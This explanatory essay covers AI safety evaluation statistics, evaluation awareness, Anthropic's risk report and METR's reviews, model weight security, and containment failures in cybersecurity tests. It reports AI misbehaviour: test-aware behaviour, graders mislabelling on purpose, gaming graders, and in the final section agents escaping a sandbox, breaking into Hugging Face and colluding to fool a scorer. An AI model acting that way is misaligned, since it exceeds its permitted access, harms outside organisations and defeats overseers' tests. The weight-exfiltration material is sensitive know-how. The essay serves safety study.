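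Anthropic also searched Opus 4.8's training transcripts for unexpected behaviour, monitored a pilot period of internal use and brought in outside testers. One tester, Andon Labs, which has models run a simulated retail business, found that Opus 4.8 no longer showed the troubling behaviour of earlier models. Anthropic had traced some of Opus 4.7's misbehaviour to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and had removed that training. The new model was also worse at business, a small example of an alignment tax.

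### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers run n independent tests that resemble those uses. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people then use the model 100 million times, that result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses, testers would need 300 million tests without a failure. Running that many tests is feasible with one-line questions, but not with agent tasks that take hours.

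A bound of 0.03% is good enough for many purposes, such as limiting rude replies. It is much less reassuring if a single failure could mean that a model corrupts a company's safety research or copies itself to an outside server.

Tests are also less independent than they look. If testers run 50 scenarios 200 times each, they get 10,000 transcripts, but a failure that depends on the type of situation has only 50 chances to appear. The upper bound for that failure is nearer 3/50, or 6% of situations. Even if Anthropic's 2,600 audit sessions had all been independent and shown no failures, the bound would have been about 0.12%.

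Testers partly make up for running few tests by having the auditor spend its sessions trying to provoke the target. Failures should therefore be much more common in these tests than in ordinary use, so finding none should be stronger evidence of safety than the formula suggests, but nobody knows how much stronger. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use from the rate under provocation, testers would need to know how often ordinary use is that provocative and whether they have thought of the right provocations.

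### AI graders and their blind spots

The calculation is also valid only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a fraction s of them, a test with no detected failures limits s × p, and the bound on p rises to 3/(sn). A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the bound.

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains a real failure, and a grader catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. In a million transcripts, it will catch 90 real failures and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 100 of its warnings will identify a real failure. Developers can add another filter to reduce the number of warnings, but it can also discard real failures. In Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, such a filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk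 Report*, it also discarded most of the real cases in two of the company's evaluations. Researchers then read about 50 of the remaining transcripts a week.

Evaluators can check graders against transcripts that people have labelled. AISI did this with a grader for cheating. It revised the grader several times to reduce false alarms, then used cases that people had found to estimate how many the grader missed. AISI still treated its counts of cheating as lower bounds. People can label only the cheating they recognise, so the estimate would not reflect a type that neither they nor the grader had thought of.

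Another objection is that the graders are closely related to the target. For Opus 4.8, the investigating and scoring models were Mythos Preview and a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, both from the same company as the target and probably trained on similar data with similar methods. If that training gave them all the same wrong standard of acceptable behaviour, the grader would miss the resulting failures. Adding a second grader from the same family might not help much. Two graders that each miss 10% of failures will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones.

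A grader might also mislabel transcripts deliberately. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents did so to influence what happened later. The experimenters built these scenarios to draw out failures, so the results are poor evidence of how often a grader would do this in practice. But they show that labelling isn't automatically safe to hand to a model.

Anthropic partly addresses these problems in several ways. Its staff read transcripts, it uses more than one grader, and outside groups such as AISI run their own tests. It has also deliberately trained models to misbehave and found the misbehaviour easy to detect, though it was not subtle. A Claude model can also criticise Anthropic's work. Claude's review of the August 2026 risk report, which Anthropic printed in the report, raised the concern that training might have fitted the models to the alignment assessment.

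The outside tests are the best of these answers, because a different institution chooses the scenarios and decides what counts as a failure. Human review is weaker than it seems, because people who read only the transcripts a grader has flagged correct its false alarms but never see its misses. To measure a shared blind spot, they would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts that the graders passed, and because failures are rare, that sample would have to be large.

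### When the model recognises the test

A clean result carries over to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose it recognises a fraction a of its tests and never misbehaves in those, while in the rest it fails as often as it would in real use. The failure rate in testing is then (1 − a)p, and after n clean tests the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − a)n)

If the model recognises half of the tests, 10,000 clean ones are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.06%. If it recognises 96%, the rate could be as high as 0.75%, or 750,000 failures in 100 million uses. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no bound. This is a pessimistic calculation, since few people think that current systems behave well only when they detect a test. But it shows why evaluation awareness is a different kind of problem from a small sample. Running more tests of the same sort lowers the bound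 slowly if the model recognises some of them, but cannot establish one if it recognises them all.

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a fairly ordinary open model, and could separate test prompts from real ones. The probes also correctly classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that the model represented those tests as artificial. But a model can represent this difference without acting on it, so these findings alone don't show that any test was misleading.

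Later models began to discuss openly whether they were being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that the rate of such discussion rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models reasoned about what the grader wanted and searched for files with names like "grader.py". Reinforcement learning may encourage this, since a model that works out how its task is scored will often score higher. Hobbhahn also reported that removing evaluation awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour less common, so tests may understate how often a model that recognises them would misbehave in deployment.

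Counting how often a model writes about tests or graders gives only a rough measure of how often it considers them. Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated audit, but according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card's findings, Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and changes in their wording. The count can also be far too low. In about 0.1% of Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning episodes, the model openly speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. When Anthropic examined the model's activations, it found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of the episodes it sampled, and signs of adapting to exploit one in about 0.5%. The 0.5% figure is the fairer comparison with the 0.1%, and it is five times as high, although Anthropic thought some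 of those cases were benign.

When AISI asked Opus 4.8 to distinguish tests from real deployment data, the model did so with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. Without being asked, Opus 4.8 mentioned testing in 26.3% of sabotage tests, up from 21.7% for Opus 4.7, but in only 1.2% of continuation tests, down from 3.4%.

The figure was far higher for Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure should not go straight into the formula above, because a model can consider a possibility and reject it, or consider it and behave no differently. If a model had the same suspicion in 96% of its real work, it might also behave the same way there as in tests. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 suggest that the suspicion often affects its behaviour,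 but neither they nor AISI's figure shows how much.

Developers have tried to examine that difference by making tests more realistic and, in the steering experiments, by suppressing recognition of tests. Opus 4.8 still rated simulated transcripts as less realistic than genuine sessions, though running tests in a working copy of Anthropic's coding tool appeared to reduce its suspicion. Apollo Research (2026) warned that more capable models should be better at concealing that they have recognised a test. If so, fewer recorded cases of recognition could mean either better tests or better concealment.

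### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

A developer still has to decide whether to use a model, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains the most detailed public attempt to justify such a decision. Its misalignment section covers Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. The section considers whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation could use that access to raise the risk of a later catastrophe. It lists eight ways this might happen, including sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code or training data to help future models, escaping with its own weights and undermining government decisions.

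Anthropic divides the risk according to whether it has reason to think the misalignment exists ("known" or "unknown") and how widely it occurs. "Pervasive" misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. "Context-dependent" misalignment appears in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. The risk from each kind is a product:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

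Anthropic estimates these factors in words instead of numbers, and doesn't estimate all of them separately.

| Kind of misalignment | Existence and expected harm | Chance that safeguards prevent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Exists, but expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

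Two further claims cover what the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that the list of eight pathways is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low.

Most of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. In Anthropic's tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing out their steps and at disguising their actions. If Claim 1 is right, a badly misaligned model would probably have left traces, so finding none is meaningful evidence that the models are not badly misaligned. Otherwise, the lack of traces means little, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail too.

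Mowshowitz points out that the evidence for Claim 1 comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise and underperform on. He accepts the claim for now, partly because evidence from the models' internals gives some reassurance. Anthropic lists four possible limitations of the argument: covert capabilities stronger than it believes, more widespread evaluation awareness, sudden changes as models grow, and context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find or more harmful than expected.

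The case for Claim 3 combines several weaker judgements. Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and given the alignment assessment, but only "somewhat unlikely" given what it knows about the training and its experiments with deliberately misaligned models. Together, these reasons can justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't all fail together. The two stronger judgements both assume that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment, so both depend on Claim 1. On the other hand, misalignment that appeared across most situations would be hard for even a careful model to hide over months of internal use, and Mowshowitz, who rejects much of the report, accepts this claim.

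Claim 4 is easier to challenge. Anthropic supports it with similar arguments but less confidence, adding that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe and that present models are not capable enough. But Mowshowitz observes that misalignment Anthropic would define as "context-dependent" could arise simply when the model is confident it isn't being tested. Such misalignment could be common in real use and never appear in a test that the model recognised. The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because it depends on how often testers would encounter the misalignment rather than how often users would.

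For Claim 5, Anthropic argues that a model would usually have to try many times to do serious harm, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. If monitoring has only a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it misses all 30 of 30 attempts is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. As with tests, independence is doubtful, because whatever hides one attempt may hide the next. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice the attempts. The company did not learn that some of its cybersecurity tests had been connected to the open internet until events at OpenAI prompted a review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed one of four cases in which Claude had broken into real systems.

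He thinks Claim 6 is wrong. If pervasive misalignment exists and is still unknown, detection has already failed, so there is little reason to expect the same safeguards to contain it. This seems right about detection, and it affects the last factor in the multiplication. That factor has to be the share of harm that gets through if Anthropic has missed something large, and its safeguards would presumably perform worse in that case than otherwise. Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", so the overall conclusion depends mostly on Claim 3.

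Anthropic thought these arguments would probably still support its earlier rating of "very low", but it raised the rating to "low" partly because it had become less certain. Neither term is strictly defined, so the change is better evidence of the company's confidence than of the size of the risk.

### What METR accepted and what it did not

METR had reviewed this line of argument from the beginning. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from that summer's models as very low, and METR endorsed the rating but questioned some of the evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and the assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour, which gave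 METR the impression that it might have missed more.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use is good evidence because it involves real work at a scale no test can match, but this evidence comes after the release decision and covers only failures that somebody notices. Model 2 has no such record, and Anthropic has no plans to release it.

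Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October. They agreed with the report's conclusion, and their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

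METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with Anthropic's rating, but its reasoning relied on the models' limited capability. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks after the review appeared. To keep the same rating as capabilities grow, Anthropic would need better evidence about the models' aims or about its ability to catch them misbehaving, and METR found the report weak in both areas.

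Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while the company reviewed the text. METR gained employee-like access only after this review, under terms set out in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

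Readers still can't see the examples that lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring, so they have to take METR's word on that point. Ajeya Cotra had criticised this sort of dependence a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argued that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. She wanted outside investigators to spend less effort on certifying companies' arguments and more on producing evidence, and to publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

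## Protecting model weights from theft

Tests and monitoring cover only the copies of a model that its developer controls. Someone who steals the weights can run another copy elsewhere, where the developer can't filter the answers, see the thief's requests or cut off access. The thief can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) treats such retraining as probably easy for anyone who has the weights.

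A developer can usually cut off misused access to a model, but it can't shut off a stolen copy of the weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The key had worked on Mythos Preview for about two weeks, with no filter to block dangerous biology. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody had taken any weights.

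A thief also avoids most of the cost of developing the model. A report on weight security by the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but an engineer can memorise it, and the structure of the weights may reveal it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked permanently.

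Weights can be stolen from the first training snapshot onward, whether or not the developer releases the model. They may be most dangerous before release, when helpful-only versions exist and the filters may not be ready. Withholding a model also protects the public only while nobody copies it. Anyone who had stolen Mythos Preview, for example, would have had the hacking skills that led Anthropic to withhold it. Weight security has to be in place when training starts, because others may already have the model by the time the developer decides whether to release it.

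### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, including phishing, bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could carry out each. It then defined five security levels (SLs) by the most capable attacker that a system could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

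| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login, software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers and never on personal devices, encryption, logs of access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, approval by several people, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
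| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, confidential computing, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, very few trusted suppliers, protection equal to that for top-secret information, eight independent layers |

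At SL3, the developer has to assume that attackers already have an unexpected advantage, such as an employee's access or a "zero-day" (a software flaw unknown to the vendor). At SL4, it has to build the most critical protections into hardware rather than relying on software. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Strength in one area of security doesn't make up for weakness in another. Even excellent encryption won't protect the weights if a second, badly protected copy exists, or if an attacker can bribe someone who has the keys.

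The levels are a useful common vocabulary, but the highest ones rest on judgements that experts dispute. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. About SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operations. This disagreement is hard to settle by studying publicly known thefts, because many of the national security experts said the vast majority of such attacks they knew of had never become public.

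### Limiting people, hardware and networks

An attacker can bribe, threaten or impersonate anyone with access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can ease the conflict between security and researchers' access. Most researchers need to run or fine-tune a model but never need to read the whole weights file, so a developer can give them an interface that lets them work with the model without being able to read the whole file.

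Requiring a second person's approval reduces the risk from people who still have access to the weights. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. This means one stolen account or one corrupt employee is no longer enough to steal the weights. The rule protects less against two people working together, or against an attacker who finds a flaw in the system that enforces it.

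Ordinary encryption protects model weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them, and an intruder who controls the machine could read them at that point. Confidential computing addresses this gap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out how an AI chip could prevent such theft. It is a draft standard written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier developers. When the chip starts up, it checks that its internal software carries the manufacturer's signature. It then uses a key built in at the factory to prove its identity and show what software it is running. The sender passes it the encrypted weights only after these steps. The chip blocks the host computer from the relevant memory, decrypts the weights, does the computation, and encrypts any protected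 data again before the host regains access.

Current chips do only part of this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a protected area of the host's main processor, and that commercial designs aren't meant to resist physical attacks. An intruder might also combine individually harmless operations to leak data. Even so, confidential computing was one of two things RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on. They saw it as the next strategic step, though it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

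The draft standard also calls for an "air-gapped" network, with no connection to any outside network, for developing, training and internally using the most sensitive models. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold only the weights and the systems that must use them directly. Staff must test and sign all code before it runs in an enclave. Research experiments that a model designs and runs itself take place outside the enclave on confined machines. Training data comes from outside the network and can carry an attack, so staff keep it in a separate area until it passes screening. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no available screening would catch a sophisticated attacker's data.

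An air gap can also fail. RAND's list includes attacks across air gaps and "side-channel" attacks that recover information from a machine's electrical or radio emissions.

All of these defences depend on hardware that hasn't been tampered with. Someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. The draft standard therefore calls for developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays, and pass the security requirements down to their suppliers' suppliers. Connections between sites have to go through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Developers can't easily use different manufacturers for AI chips, because so few companies make them.

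### Illustration: how long it takes to copy a model

Model weights have one advantage over most secrets, which is that they take up a lot of space. A developer can use this by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold them. If the stolen data has size S and the thief can send it out at a rate R, the copying time is

T = S / R

A hypothetical model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 TB. Copying it over a 10 Gbit/s network link, which carries 1.25 GB a second, would take about 27 minutes. If transfers were capped at 10 GB a day, it would take 200 days.

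| Case | Data to copy | Rate | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open link | 2 TB | 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes |
| Capped | 2 TB | 10 GB a day | 200 days |
| Capped, weights compressed to a quarter | 0.5 TB | 10 GB a day | 50 days |
| Higher cap | 2 TB | 100 GB a day | 20 days |
| Higher cap, weights compressed to a quarter | 0.5 TB | 100 GB a day | 5 days |

These are minimum times because they assume the thief uses the whole allowance. A 27-minute theft could be over before anyone reads the first alert. If the theft takes 200 days, the security team has much longer to notice it, and the model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

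The lower rows show how quickly the protection can shrink. A thief doesn't need a perfect copy, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that compressing the weights makes theft more feasible. It also calls upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences. However, the cap has to leave room for legitimate traffic. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 10 GB is 2.5 billion tokens. If ten million customers each receive 1,000 tokens a day, they need 40 GB a day, so the cap has to be at least that high.

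RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views could be right about different models, because a cap works well for a huge model with a few hundred internal users and badly for a smaller one that serves the public. Thiergart and colleagues say that their version assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

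An intruder might also hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. Language models pick their words partly at random, so an intruder who controls the server could use those choices to encode data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that checks the outputs for signs of this. A theft that would have taken two days would then take more than a year. By itself, the check only detects hidden data, but a developer could hold back any answer that failed and generate it again.

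No network limit affects a disk in somebody's pocket, which is why the higher levels also require guards, searches and rules about devices.

Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data in May 2025. The company wrote in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult. Setting the limits had already been useful because it forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

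### What the strongest measures cost

The draft SL5 standard would first slow down research. It bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves, yet much machine-learning research consists of trying something, looking at the result and changing a line. Interpretability research would suffer in particular because it needs direct access to the weights, so researchers would have to do it inside an enclave, using only code that staff had already tested and signed. A developer with a week for pre-release checks would complete fewer of them, so securing a model can leave less time to find out whether it is safe. Outside auditors, who often need more access than ordinary customers have, would face the same restrictions.

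Under the draft, only people with the highest of five internal clearances may also enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them must be there at all times. Phones, cameras and wireless equipment must stay outside.

Isolation would also require a developer to build a separate network for its most sensitive models, alongside the one it uses for everything else. Each enclave has to fit within one facility, and enclaves at different sites can't connect directly, so any transfer above the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They suggest an alternative, which they call speculative, in which the sites exchange their updates by disk once a day.

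The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that monitoring tools that work in an ordinary company may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre. Responding to a suspected intrusion can mean stopping the machines, which costs money for every hour they are idle. Staff who see an ambiguous alert therefore have a reason to let the training run continue.

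The conflict with serving customers is harder to manage. RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The draft SL5 network avoids this problem by having no outside connections, so it can support training and internal use but can't serve the public. If the developer also puts the weights on public-facing servers, an attacker can steal them there. For now, SL5 makes most sense for models that a developer keeps to itself, because selling a model means protecting it less well.

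Better hardware might change this. RAND recommended developing sealed modules that would run a model and let text in and out but never release the weights. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needed. A tamper-proof module of this kind ranked eighth in importance, but it still had to be designed and built.

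### What to plan before building a data centre

A developer can add many protections to systems that are already running. In 2025, Anthropic added two-person approval, stricter code review, a rule that company devices may run only approved programs, and its first limits on outgoing data. A developer can also reduce the number of people with access without building anything. These changes irritate staff and require engineering time, but most take only weeks or months.

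Securing a building takes longer. The draft standard requires protected areas with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, almost no windows, shielding against radio leakage, and a power supply that doesn't reveal what the machines are doing. Adding these around thousands of working chips would be very disruptive. Secure chips take even longer, because their security features take years to develop and a customer can influence the design only at an early stage. Vetting staff and suppliers is also slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. The delay gave it enough time for the quicker measures, but not for a new building or a new chip.

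For this reason, the SL5 Task Force wants developers to prepare before they know that they need SL5. It aims for them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. That may be too late. The draft is mainly for a company that is close to fully automating AI research. It cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a suggestion from Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be building its own successors in as little as one or two years. If those forecasts are right, the defences would arrive at about the same time as the models that need them, or later.

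This is the clearest case so far for requiring protection from the start. If a developer waits until its tests show that a model is worth a major state's effort to steal, it will have to guard the finished model during the years it takes to build the necessary security.

Official standards are at an early stage. In mid-2026 the US standards agency NIST released a first draft on the security of AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. NIST (2026) also published the agenda for a July workshop, which lists presentations on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3. A company that starts building a data centre today has to guess what the final rules will require.

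### What developers promise, and the problem of states

Nearly all the company policies that METR compared promise some weight security, but how much such a promise means depends on which attackers it covers. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which took effect with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, along with about ten other groups with comparable resources.

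Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", a term that covers anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights. Two-person approval offers some protection against them, but the standard doesn't guarantee that it is enough. ASL-3 otherwise resembles RAND's SL3, but it provides for less protection against insiders, whom SL3 is meant to stop.

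The company supported the promise with more than 100 security controls and had 5.2% of its employees working on security or closely related tasks, just inside the 5–10% it had expected to need. It also wrote that it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks. Some developers were further behind. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, a practice that RAND's benchmark rules out at SL2.

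By August 2026, the promise had not changed much. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, the protections still don't cover sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack, and Anthropic believes no frontier developer has reached that standard. Anthropic's report lists ten controls, including bandwidth limits and two-person approval. The company removed caveats about six of them from the public version without identifying which six, so readers can't tell which controls have known weaknesses. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details that could help attackers, but this leaves the public relying on the company's word.

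Anthropic originally gave a reason for not requiring protection against the strongest attackers: it expected the model to add little to the harm they could already do. That was plausible for Opus 4, but it is much less plausible for a model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release. A state might also want the weights to speed up its own AI research.

Anthropic expects weight security to get harder, and rud.is finds its reasons plausible. New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies. AI improves attackers' tools faster than defenders can improve. And as developers check customers more carefully and make it harder to train imitation models on their models' answers, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

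Experts still disagree about whether anyone can keep out a top-priority state operation. The SL5 draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Such an attacker can reuse tools built for other targets and needs only one route to the weights, so the developer has to close every route. The pessimists among RAND's experts have a strong case that no defence can guarantee security, but defences can still be worthwhile. Even the strongest states run only a handful of operations at this level, and a defence that makes a quick, silent theft take longer gives the developer more chances to catch it.

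Companies probably can't reach SL5 alone. A private employer can interview an applicant's references, but it can't investigate the applicant as a government would for a security clearance, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough for SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted gave the highest importance to a government strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI. They also wanted public money for protections that no single company could justify commercially. Three of the Gekker paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that some of the recommendations would help its business. This conflict of interest is less of a concern for the deterrence recommendation, because Irregular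 doesn't sell deterrence.

Even if the weights were perfectly protected, a rival could still catch up by stealing the methods that make models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines this kind of theft. The methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and somebody can sometimes pass them on in a short conversation, which an air gap does little to prevent. A rival that steals only the methods must still find the chips and data and train its own model, which takes time that a thief with the weights would not need.

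## Keeping models contained during training and testing

Besides securing a model's weights against outsiders, developers and testers have to keep the model from reaching people and systems outside the test or training environment. Between July 21 and August 4, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests, although the testers had meant them to attack only practice targets.

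### Why a test of dangerous skills is risky

Many cybersecurity tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and bring back a piece of secret data, the flag, as proof that it got in. Testers want to know the most the model could do for a determined attacker, so they switch off the filters that normally block hacking. They may also give the model software tools, internet access and many hours to work, because a real attacker would have them all.

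Each of these choices makes the result more informative but removes something that might have prevented an accident. The testers have also told the model to attack, so its usual reluctance to hack no longer protects outsiders, who have to rely on the sandbox and on the model's judgement about which systems it may attack.

The three organisations had settled on different amounts of internet access, and models caused trouble under all of them.

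| Tester | Internet access the tester intended | How the models reached outsiders | Time before the tester noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None, except software packages from an internal service | They exploited an unknown flaw in that service | Eleven days |
| Anthropic | None | A misconfiguration had left the connection open | Up to seven months |
| AISI | Open | They used the access they had | Up to three days |

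### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified software flaw. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on a research model that the company never intended to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The problem began two months earlier, during training. OpenAI reports that on May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task that was accidentally impossible because it depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to break through the service that supplied software packages. Over the following days, other agents began leaving notes for one another on that service, and by May 26 some had used it to get online. An internal team noticed some of this around the time it happened.

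On June 27, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the package service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents reached the public internet again the next day.

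Between July 10 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They used passwords and keys that people had accidentally exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own code on its production servers and copy four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity on its own side until July 19, and connected it to the break-in a day later.

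Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received impossible tasks, because the benchmark's designers hadn't realised that some of the specified flaws couldn't be exploited.

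Within hours, the agents had worked out how to cheat by producing the correct flag without breaking into anything. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way, so they organised large joint projects to fool it. METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the scorer worked, whereas The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check, and the simple cheat would have worked.

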